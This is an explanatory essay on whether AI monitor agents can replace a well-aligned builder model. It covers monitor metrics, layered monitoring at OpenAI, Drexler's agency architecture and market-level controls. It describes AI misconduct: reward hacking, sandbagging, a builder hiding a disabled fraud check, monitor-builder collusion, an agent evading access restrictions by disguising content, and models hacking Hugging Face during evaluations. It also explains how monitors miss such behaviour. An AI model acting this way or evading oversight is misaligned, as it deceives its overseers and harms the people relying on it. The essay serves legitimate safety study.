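# Monitor agents over builder agents: can AI systems that check other AI systems take the place of a perfectly aligned model?

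## What are monitor agents and builder agents, and what is being proposed?

A monitor agent is an AI system that checks the output or conduct of another AI system and flags, blocks or reports any problems it finds. A builder agent is an AI system that carries out a task, such as writing code, by taking many steps with tools. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes monitors that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use to track other AI systems during training, evaluation and deployment.

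Some researchers want to rely much more on this arrangement. They doubt that anyone will make a single model behave perfectly, and would instead base safety on how many agents, checks, permissions and institutions work together. This approach is called ecosystem-level oversight.

### Agents, alignment and the written record

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an AI agent keeps working towards a goal. It might open a file, run a command, read the result and then choose the next step. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists browsing the internet, writing and running code, and collaborating with other agents among the things agents now do. An agent has a language model at its centre, and ordinary software passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Monitor and builder are therefore roles that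 the same model can fill, depending on its instructions.

Alignment is the degree to which a model itself pursues what its developers and users intend, without outside checks. It is separate from ability. If a programmer asks an agent to make a failing test pass, a well-aligned agent fixes the fault that the test exposed, while a badly aligned one, possibly just as skilled, deletes the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the task-setter did not intend. Another form of misconduct is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance on an exam meant to find out how dangerous a model is. Developers can train against such behaviour and test for it, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states, "Alignment is not solved."

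A monitor relies mostly on text. A transcript is the full record of an agent's run, including its instructions, actions, tool results and any written reasoning. The model writes this reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it acts or answers. It is valuable to a monitor because it may reveal a plan to misbehave before any misbehaviour happens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other groups, recommends reading the chain of thought but acknowledges that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed.

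"Monitorability" in these titles is a property of the builder. UK AISI define it as how well observers can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Two equally aligned builders can differ in monitorability if one writes out its reasoning and the other does not.

### One code change, one reviewer

A company that processes card payments might ask a builder agent to make its refund page load faster. The builder edits three files and submits the change. A monitor agent reviews the change before it is merged, or added to the company's main body of code. The monitor either lets the change pass or flags it with a reason, and a human engineer looks at any flagged change.

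The change could have two quite different problems. The new code might refund a customer twice if the customer clicks twice, which is a mistake. Or the builder might have switched off a slow fraud check to reach the speed target and left that out of its summary, which is misconduct. The monitor has to catch both, but the builder might have hidden something only in the second case.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer of this sort at OpenAI that automatically checks every code change submitted inside the company. The invented figures below show how to score such a reviewer over 100 changes.

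| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change has a real problem | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Change is harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real problems, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The catch rate, which technical papers usually call recall, is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that the monitor wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real problems, here 8 of 17, or about 47%.

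Precision behaves in a way that surprises people, because it depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If only 10 of 10,000 changes contain deliberate sabotage, the same monitor still catches 8 of them. It also flags a tenth of the 9,990 harmless changes, which is 999 false alarms, so precision drops from 47% to under 1%. The monitor's error rates haven't changed, but the engineer who reads its alarms now finds more than a hundred false ones for each real one. Ordinary bugs are common and sabotage is presumably rare, so a monitor that works well for finding bugs may be close to unusable for finding sabotage.

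A company can ask for fewer alarms, usually at the price of more misses. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for higher precision, on the ground that people bypass a noisy tool and a bypassed tool protects nobody. Their rule for whether a finding is worth raising weighs three quantities:

(chance it is correct × cost saved) − cost of a human check − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm).

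Under this rule, a possible flaw in the payment system may justify an alarm even if it is unlikely to be real, while a spelling mistake in someone's private notebook may not, even if the reviewer is certain of it.

The table does not show why two bad changes got through. The builder and monitor may both have misunderstood the same refund rule. If they fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce, this is called correlated failure. Alternatively, the monitor may have recognised that the fraud check was off and approved the change anyway as part of collusion, in which the monitor and builder act together against the people they serve. Both cases are counted in the same cell of the table, so the count alone cannot distinguish them.

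### What a monitor sees, when it acts and what it may do

Monitors differ most in what they look at. An output monitor reads only the finished product, which in the example is the three edited files. An action monitor also reads the steps, so it could notice that the builder opened a file of customer passwords while making a change that looks clean. A monitor with access to the chain of thought might find a line about the fraud check being too slow to keep. An activation monitor examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, instead of text. It looks for patterns that researchers have linked to behavior such as deception.

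UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* sorts oversight along similar lines and adds the messages that agents send one another as a source of evidence. In a summary of the same research, Jordan Taylor of UK AISI ranks the chain of thought as the most informative source at present, and treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum, adequate where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Simple methods for examining a model's internals have begun to reach commercial products, while more ambitious ones remain experimental. Many monitors combine sources. UK AISI reports that developers typically have one frontier agent review both the actions and the reasoning text of another.

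Timing matters too. Some monitors act before an action takes effect. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe such a monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a fenced-off area where it may read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. When it asks to do something outside the fence, a separate agent approves or denies the request. An illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use gives a feel for the proportions:

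- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The reviewing agent examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials Codex found a safer way to go on, and after 3 it stopped to ask the user.

OpenAI uses a second agent for this rather than relying on the first to follow the rules. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewing agent has only one narrow question to settle. They acknowledge that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and that a model that hides its intent could word a harmful request so that it looks harmless. Anthropic puts its checkpoint at each tool call instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories)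 that screens every call and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

Other monitors read transcripts after the run is over. They cannot prevent anything in that run, but they can see all of it at once, including patterns spread across steps that look innocent individually. The code reviewer in the running example is one of the monitors that act beforehand, because it checks the builder's finished code before the merge, and the code cannot affect customers' money until then.

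Finally, monitors differ in what they are allowed to do. A monitor may flag a case for a person to look at, block the action, or investigate what happened by going through logs and files and running its own tools. A false alarm from a monitor that flags wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while one from a monitor that blocks halts legitimate work. Large developers use several kinds together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, backed by human responders.

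### Three scales

In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, AI governance specialist Séb Krier divides these checks into those within one product, those within one organisation, and those between organisations.

A builder and its monitor can be parts of the same product. The payment company buys a coding assistant that reviews its own builder's changes before an employee sees them, so one vendor made both parts. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's Codex, for example, uses the same underlying model to generate code and to review it.

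Within an organisation, the checks span many tools and teams. The payment company's security department might run a second monitor over the transcripts of all the firm's builders, whichever products they came from, and set permissions so that no builder can edit the monitor's instructions. Departments staffed by people check one another in much the same way.

The builder may also belong to another organisation, such as an outside supplier that provides the refund code. The payment company did not train the supplier's agent and may never see its transcripts, so it may have only the delivered code to examine. It can still run its own monitor on each delivery and, rather than trust the supplier's intentions, demand cryptographic proof of where the code came from and which tests it passed. Humans can also do the checking. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn,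 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside an AI developer and test the developer's claims about its monitors. It reports a first pilot with OpenAI.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who favour monitors may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one is often mistaken for an argument for another.

The mildest claim is that monitors add a useful layer, catching some problems that other safeguards miss without raising too many false alarms. Developers mostly describe monitoring this way in their own documents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents monitoring alongside model alignment, sandboxing and blocking safeguards as "defense in depth". The company's user documentation, *Auto-review*, says that the reviewing agent should complement good sandbox design and other monitoring, not replace them.

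A stronger claim is that monitors let a company safely use a builder that is less well aligned than it would otherwise need. In the running example, suppose the company can tolerate 2 bad merges in every 100 changes, and its engineers stop every bad change that the monitor flags. Without a monitor, the builder may submit at most 2 bad changes per 100. With a monitor that misses 20% of bad changes, it may submit 10, because only 2 of those will get through. In general, if *t* is the tolerable rate of bad merges and *m* is the miss rate, the builder's rate of bad changes can rise to *t*/*m*. This calculation assumes that *m* stays the same as the builder gets worse.

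The strongest claim is that monitors replace the need for an aligned builder. On this view, the company could use a builder that would harm it at any opportunity and rely on the surrounding system to stop the harm. If any change might contain sabotage, then by the same arithmetic the monitors' miss rate has to be as low as the tolerable rate of harm, even against a builder that chooses when and how to sabotage its work. The tolerable rate might be 2 in 100 for a faulty refund page, but it would be far lower for a leak of every customer's card details.

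The claim that monitor agents can take the place of an aligned model is contested. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. They disagreed about whether monitoring actions, backed by safeguards such as blocking or rolling back suspicious outputs, will be enough to prevent harm, or whether developers will need stronger evidence beforehand that the model itself is aligned. Krier, who argues for systems of checkers, still calls model alignment "necessary, but arguably insufficient".

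## Why rely on a system of checkers instead of one well-behaved model?

The case for checkers is older than coding agents. Researchers first made it against the prediction that one laboratory would build a single AI far more capable than any person, and that everything would depend on whether that AI had the right goals. Krier recalls that people who expected this future thought a laboratory had to solve alignment before building the system, because it would get one chance and no warning. Critics doubt that a single agent has to have so much capability. Some also doubt that one laboratory's well-behaved agent would protect anybody from the agents others build.

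### Dividing one powerful agent into separate jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) started from the services people want AI to provide, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single service needs every ability an AI could have, and developing new services can itself be a service. A large enough collection of task-specific systems could therefore do whatever a general agent could, including improving AI, without any one system doing it all.

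Drexler gives several reasons why this would be safer. Developers can release each system as fixed software that doesn't learn while performing its task, so earlier test results still apply. They can decide what information a system receives and what it keeps between tasks. The harder they optimise it for a bounded job, the less capacity it has for anything else. And because the systems are separate, some can review, test and attack the work of others. Drexler considers diversity among the systems essential, since a reviewer with the same knowledge and objectives as the system it reviews adds little.

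A later essay, Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), turns this into a scheme for large tasks called an agency architecture. It separates four roles:

- **Proposing:** AI models compete to write plans and to criticise each other's plans.
- **Choosing:** People pick a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it.
- **Executing:** Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
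- **Overseeing:** Other AI systems track spending, milestones and legal compliance, and report to people, who can revise the plan.

If the payment company wanted to replace its whole refund system, one model would plan the replacement but never touch the code. Builders with no influence over the goal would write the code, and monitors would oversee the work.

An obvious worry is that the proposing models could manipulate the people who choose. Drexler's 2019 answer concerns how developers score advice. If they score a planning model on the results it brings about, its expected score is

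(chance that people accept the plan) × (value of the plan if they accept it).

A model that proposes plans can raise its score by improving them or by making them look better than they are. If developers score only how good the plans are, persuasion won't raise its score. But developers may not want to do this. Drexler concedes that companies competing for users may favour AI that gives appealing but harmful advice.

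The scheme assumes that large tasks divide cleanly into these roles, that people will keep the roles apart even when a single agent would be more convenient, and that the separate systems will not collude. Drexler did not treat any of these assumptions as settled. In his 2019 report, he predicts that somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, finds no sharp boundary between a service and an agent, and warns that closely connected services might start behaving like one agent. One general language model can now fill every role, as when the model behind Codex both writes code and reviews it. The roles can still be separated, but separating them does not automatically provide the diversity that Drexler relies on.

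Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues go further in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* and propose limiting each agent on purpose. They call an agent bounded if limits on its information, memory, computing power or tools make it fall short on some set of goals. A calculator, for example, is close to perfect at arithmetic but useless for proving theorems. In the systems they propose, each agent has a contract that fixes the inputs it accepts, the tools and data it may use, and the records it must leave. The contracts separate the ingredients of harm by keeping knowledge apart from authority, planning from execution, and proposal from approval. An office assistant, for example, should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted web pages and the ability to send messages outside the company, because someone could steal the data by hiding instructions in a web page.

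Limits of this kind reduce what a monitor has to catch. In the refund example, a monitor with a 20% miss rate would overlook the disabled fraud check one time in five, but a builder without permission to edit that check cannot disable it unless the permission system fails. Restricting permissions does not prevent the bug that refunds a customer twice, because that bug is in code the builder has to edit.

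Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that bounded agents deliver less general capability for the same computing power, and that the overhead of coordinating them may exceed what specialisation saves. They also note that a single agent may do better on a task that needs one long chain of reasoning. Planning and persuasion are useful for good work as well as for harm, so developers cannot always remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. The orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work and assigns it, could itself become a single powerful agent if it sees everything and directs all the others. They suggest using several orchestrators with narrow mandates that check one another, and escalating safety-critical decisions to people. In this position paper, they argue mostly from firms, markets and living organisms, and call for research into when bounded systems beat single models.

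### Other people's models

Krier argues that badly aligned models would exist even if one laboratory built a perfectly aligned one. He expects capable agents to become cheap to train, so some developers will make mistakes, some will be reckless and some will build malicious agents deliberately. A company that deals with the outside world will meet these agents however well aligned its own builder agent is. Drexler makes the same point about superintelligence in his later essay. He argues that a method that guaranteed good behaviour would not be enough for safety, because incompetent or malicious people could still build something dangerous.

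A well-behaved model can also do harm when its input doesn't show how its output will be used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harmful content is in the linked page, which the model was not given when it wrote the email. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse most office correspondence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

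Someone who reviews an account after the event can look at hundreds of requests together, and sometimes at the attack that followed, while the model has to judge each request as it arrives. A monitor that reads whole transcripts has much the same advantage over one that approves single actions.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and that its argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. The argument depends on the model lacking information that somebody else has. In the refund example, the builder that switches off a fraud check and leaves this out of its summary has information that the people around it lack. Cullen O'Keefe objects to any blanket rule in his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Narayanan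 and Kapoor also allow exceptions, such as training models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

The argument from other people's models also applies only where a company has a place to put the checks. The payment company has one because every delivery from its supplier must pass a review before the merge. But it controls no checkpoint that would stop an agent from attacking someone else's customers. And needing monitors against outsiders does not show that a company can tolerate a badly aligned builder of its own.

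### Changing the surroundings

Krier favours a system of checkers for a company's own builder agents partly because it is faster to change than a model. When a model has a bad habit, its developer can train it further to remove the habit, but this takes time and money and may leave similar habits untouched, which Krier compares to whack-a-mole. Engineers can add a checker, tighten a permission or audit a larger share of the work about as quickly as they change any other software. This assumes that somebody has noticed the habit and can describe it well enough for a checker to recognise it.

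Engineers can also require the system to check how an agent reached a result before accepting it. Krier's example is an agent that gets the answers to an evaluation by hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. A grader that checks only the answers would pass this agent, but a separate verifier that reads the record of the run can reject any answer the agent did not reach by the intended route. The payment company could likewise refuse to count a speed measurement unless the fraud check ran during the test. Krier claims only that this removes blunt forms of cheating. It does not remove subtle ones, where the agent follows the permitted route but misses the point of the task.

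Krier regards specialised checkers as a strength in themselves. Developers can train models solely for oversight, and if every agent has to communicate in a standard written form, other software can log, limit and inspect what they exchange. Krier contrasts an organisation that does its business in hallway whispers with one that puts everything in writing. Krier also argues that a checker need not be as capable as the builder, because checking is generally easier than producing.

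Engineers can also replace any agent in such a system with a copy, or feed it an invented task to see what it does. If an agent cannot distinguish a test from real work, Krier argues, its best policy is to behave as though someone is always watching. The sum is

expected penalty = chance of detection × size of the penalty,

and Krier thinks designers can raise it much more cheaply for software than for people.

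But it is unclear what would count as a penalty for software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that an AI agent "faces no real consequences" for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct. A developer can train a model to respond to penalties, but that is a way of shaping the model, which a system of checkers was supposed to make less important.

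Krier's engineering precedent is RAID, which stores data across several cheap disks so that nothing is lost when one breaks. The disks are individually less reliable than one large expensive disk, but more reliable together. Monitors could work similarly. If three monitors each miss 20% of bad changes, and their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of bad changes get past all three. Krier therefore asks for many different models, because three monitors that miss the same changes would still let 20% through.

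A broken disk usually stops responding, so the system can ignore that copy, but a monitor's wrong approval looks exactly like a correct one. The company therefore has to act on an alarm from any of the three monitors, which makes false alarms more frequent. If each monitor wrongly flags 10% of harmless changes, again independently, at least one of them will flag 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of harmless changes.

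Krier's broadest argument is a comparison with companies. A company keeps information in separate departments, limits each person's authority and has some departments check others, so it does not depend entirely on its employees' good character. Krier adds that designers can inspect and divide up software more thoroughly than they can any human organisation. But the comparison is imperfect, because company controls work on people who are mostly honest, know roughly what decent conduct is and have jobs to lose. Reid and colleagues warn against carrying these assumptions over to AI agents, which do not automatically know an organisation's standards and may interpret a task in ways no employee would. A fault in a model is also present in every agent that runs on it, whereas a bad employee is only one person. Krier accepts that human institutions decay and that rules can be gamed at the level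 of the organisation, just as an agent can game a task.

### When the danger is in the group

Each check described so far watches a particular agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Krier, think that the most important behaviour may not belong to any single agent. They hypothesise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of more limited agents, which they call "patchwork AGI".

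Their example is a financial report. One agent asks a second to search for company filings. A third extracts the figures from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first combines everything into a summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. With enough agents and good enough ways for them to find and hire one another, the network might become generally capable without any laboratory deciding to build a generally capable system. It might be unclear when the network had reached that point, and there would be no single model to test or align.

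Part of the evidence for this hypothesis is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not handle software tasks that take a skilled person more than three hours, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The economic part of the hypothesis does not depend on the limits of single agents, because businesses will often buy a cheap specialist instead of the best general model and then connect it to others.

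There is better evidence that groups can go wrong while every member does its job. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no way to communicate. Each could learn that its competitors would match a price cut. These algorithms were not language models, but *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes market simulations in which language-model agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. Someone auditing any one seller's agent would have found it pursuing its owner's profit, as intended. Only a check on the whole market could reveal the problem, and this is perhaps the clearest case in which a well-behaved individual model is not enough.

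Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence. The first is the design of the market in which agents deal with one another. The market would sit inside a sandbox with a limited number of monitored openings. Complete isolation would be safer, but agents that cannot affect the outside world have little economic value. Agents would also pay fees for the harm they cause other users of the market. For example, near-duplicate entries make a shared database harder to search, so an agent would pay a high fee to add an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee to add a new, verifiable one. Circuit breakers, like those used on stock exchanges, would slow or halt activity when warning signs rise sharply.

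The second layer sets conditions for entry. Every agent has to be aligned, withstand malicious inputs and run inside its own sandbox. When an authorised overseer tells it to stop, it has to stop both its own work and any work it has passed to other agents.

Monitoring is the third layer, and monitor agents belong mainly here. Software tracks transactions and information flows in real time, because agents interact too fast for people to follow. Human overseers have the authority to investigate and intervene, and specialists attack the system to find its weaknesses. The thresholds that trigger an intervention stay secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below them.

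Law and regulation surround the other three. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a corporation, which is legally liable as a whole even when no single employee is to blame. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Other rules would stop any group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

According to the paper, no layer is likely to be sufficient by itself, and the strength of the whole depends on the layers failing for largely unrelated reasons. The paper also says that many of the measures do not yet exist in developed form. It contains no experiment that tests the layers together.

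### Checks between companies

The market layer has the most concrete proposals for agents with different owners. Suppose the payment company hires the supplier's builder agent to write the refund code.

The builder would first need an identity. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to have a cryptographic key in a central directory, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Any agents the builder creates would be tied to the same owner. Without this, a supplier could bring a banned agent back under a new name, and an agent's record of past conduct would be of little use.

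As the builder works, its actions and main decisions go into a log that can be added to but not changed. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, a short code computed from that entry's contents. Anyone who altered an old entry would change its hash, and the following entries would no longer match. Reid and colleagues also propose that each company sign the records of its own agents. They note that a signature commits the company to its account but does not prove that the action happened.

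Before a high-risk job, the supplier would place a deposit, or stake, with a neutral party. The supplier would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the builder had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose the supplier could save $8,000 by skipping tests, and the overseer would detect this 80% of the time. Skipping tests would be unprofitable if the stake exceeded $8,000 / 0.8 = $10,000. If the overseer detected it only 20% of the time, the stake would have to exceed $40,000, which a small supplier might not be able to afford.

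The stake partly answers the objection that software faces no consequences, because the owner loses the money and so has a reason to choose and supervise the builder carefully. It offers less protection against a builder that departs from its owner's wishes during the job, which Reid and colleagues see as a central risk when agents act across company boundaries.

Payment could depend on a smart contract, a program that releases money when certain conditions are met. The program can check whether the refund page loads in under a second, but not whether the code is good. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore have an AI judge compare the work with the contract and return a pass or a fail. They acknowledge that someone might manipulate the judge, and want independent bodies to supply judges and test them strictly. The log and the stake also depend on this judging step, because somebody has to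 interpret the records and decide whether the builder was at fault.

Good records do not prevent every accident either. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Everyone can see who did what, but the company still has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest having the agent ask for confirmation before committing and adding a cooling-off period. They also report that large vendors may adopt incompatible standards for agent identity, and that no institution has clearly taken on connecting them.

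*Institutional AI* builds directly on Tomašev and colleagues' proposal. In it, Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty and how the system records and reviews evidence. They aim to set rewards and sanctions so that following the rules is each agent's best option. This requires designers to know what each agent responds to, yet the paper starts from the concern that capable models will develop hidden goals and treat rules as non-binding. A fine deters an agent that pursues money, but if designers don't know an agent's goal, they can't be sure that any fine will deter it.

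All these checks cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safer agents could lose the market as a result. An agent that runs thorough safety checks needs more computing power and responds more slowly, so buyers who cannot see the difference in safety will choose a cheaper, faster one. Economists describe the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will not pay extra for the sound one, and owners of sound cars stop selling. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful suppliers charge more, but they admit that this is hard because it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance. Krier is more optimistic and expects customers to pay for reliability once AI is cheap enough. Both could be right in different cases. The payment company will notice duplicate refunds within days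 and can change supplier, but it may never learn that one agent was less likely than another to leak its customers' data.

### How much alignment the proposals still require

None of these researchers would stop working on the models themselves. Tomašev and colleagues are the most explicit, writing in their description of the second layer that agents and components "must all be individually aligned", so market rules and monitors are additions to alignment. Pierucci and colleagues present their institutions as a complement to training on human feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is too narrow an approach, though not useless.

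Krier's position is close to the claim that monitors let a company use a less well aligned builder. Models still have to follow instructions reliably, and Krier wants work on this to continue. But with a surrounding system, a mistake in aligning one model need not cause everything to fail.

Drexler comes nearest to the claim that checks can replace alignment. He argues that people can get trustworthy answers from systems they do not trust individually, and that they don't need to guarantee a superintelligent agent's good behaviour because they don't need to build one. But his approach uses whatever imperfect alignment the individual systems have, and the later essay calls further progress on alignment "extraordinarily important", partly because better-aligned AI is more useful. His approach also requires much more than a monitor agent checking a builder agent. People choose the plans, each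 executing agent has a small task, and the systems that check one another differ in knowledge and purpose.

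## How are monitors layered over working agents today?

The monitors that AI companies run over their own agents are simpler than Drexler's agency architecture. They resemble the payment company's reviewer, except that several work in sequence and the cheaper ones select the cases that the more expensive ones see. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI lists four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The system covers the work that OpenAI's models do inside the company. OpenAI wants it to alert people early enough to intervene before an incident escalates.

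### Cheap checks first

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds little computation and can run constantly. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes an August 2026 version of the system in which such classifiers inspect the model at every sampled token. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step, so a probe can react before the builder has finished a sentence. But a probe returns only a score, and a high score for something like deception doesn't identify what the builder has done.

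Layer 1 is a second language model that reviews the builder's work. It takes far more compute than a probe, but it can give a written reason for an alarm, for instance that the builder switched off a fraud check and left this out of its summary.

Layers 2 and 3 are an investigative agent and an automated investigation. As well as reading the transcript, an investigative agent could open the edited file to see whether the fraud check is off, then search the project's records for an engineer's permission to disable it. In the August version, the probes passed anomalies to automated investigators, which searched the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to bypass safeguards. High-priority alerts immediately paged OpenAI's security and research teams.

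The reason for this order is cost. Suppose the payment company's builders complete a million runs, and each stage passes on only the runs that look suspicious. With invented prices, the bill might be:

| Stage | Runs examined | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Reviewing model | 20,000 | $0.10 | $2,000 |
| Investigating agent | 200 | $5 | $1,000 |
| Person | 20 | $100 | $2,000 |

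The whole system costs $6,000, compared with $100,000 if the reviewing model read every run and $100 million if people did. But in the real system, monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power in August as the monitored models did, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by SecurityWeek.

Saving money in this way has a price in missed cases. Krier's RAID comparison had several monitors examine the same change, with the company acting on an alarm from any of them. In a sequence, a bad change reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. Take the same three monitors as before, each of which misses 20% of real problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, and assume again that their errors are independent:

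| | Act on an alarm from any monitor | Act only if all three raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems missed | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Harmless cases flagged | 27% | 0.1% |

The sequence almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses nearly half of the real problems. It misses fewer when the monitors tend to miss the same problems, while the side-by-side arrangement misses more. If all three miss exactly the same 20%, both arrangements miss 20%, which is much worse than the side-by-side arrangement does with independent monitors.

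So the first layer should have the lowest threshold for flagging a run. Later layers will remove most of its false alarms, but they can't catch a case that never reaches them. A company can partly make up for missed cases by sending a random sample of unflagged runs straight to the expensive layers. OpenAI's checks on its system include audits of current internal traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system.

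### From one reader to four layers

The system was much simpler seven months earlier, in March. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), after each session with OpenAI's internal coding agents ended, a single strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full transcript, including the chain of thought, the tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes, it gave the session a category and a severity level, and it sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. The reviewers did not read employees' other conversations with the agents, which OpenAI presented as a benefit for privacy.

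In five months this monitor read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently works towards a hidden goal.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one run in 20,000 led to a moderate alert, so the false alarm rate at that level was at most 0.005%, compared with 10% for the invented reviewer at the payment company. People could realistically look at all of these alerts, since 1,000 in five months is about 46 a week.

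A short list of alerts doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said the test was easier for the monitor in several respects than real work. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others that nobody had reported. But employees report only what they notice, and a builder that hid its misconduct well would probably escape them too. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The absence of alerts at the highest level is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised scheming.

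Most of what it found was agents trying too hard to finish the job. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and broke one piece of work into smaller steps, none of which looked obviously wrong, before settling on an approach that respected the limits. OpenAI traced part of the problem to its own instructions, which had encouraged this behaviour, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

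This is a small real example of Krier's argument that engineers can change an agent's surroundings faster than they can retrain the agent. It also shows a limit of that argument, because the model kept some of its tendency to work around obstacles after the instructions improved.

OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, was not covered by the monitor. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers with inside access found weaknesses and incomplete coverage in the system as it stood in July and August.

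The August changes followed incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked real-world systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In OpenAI's case, the target was Hugging Face, the site in Krier's example of an agent that stole the answers to a test. The March account concerned coding agents in everyday use, but a model can also do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI therefore made the new monitoring mandatory for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning that involve tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The rule applies to models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol tier.

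In the March version, the monitor took 30 minutes to review a finished session. In the August version, responders have 30 minutes to prove conclusively that a high-priority alert is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity, even if nobody has established that the builder did anything wrong. This makes precision more important, because a false alarm that people can't quickly explain may interrupt an expensive training run.

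SecurityWeek names two automated stages in the August system, and the October account lists four. OpenAI also expects AI models will have to do most of its security work, including defending against other models, so that protection can grow with the models' abilities. People would then see an even smaller share of the evidence.

### What a developer does with the alarms

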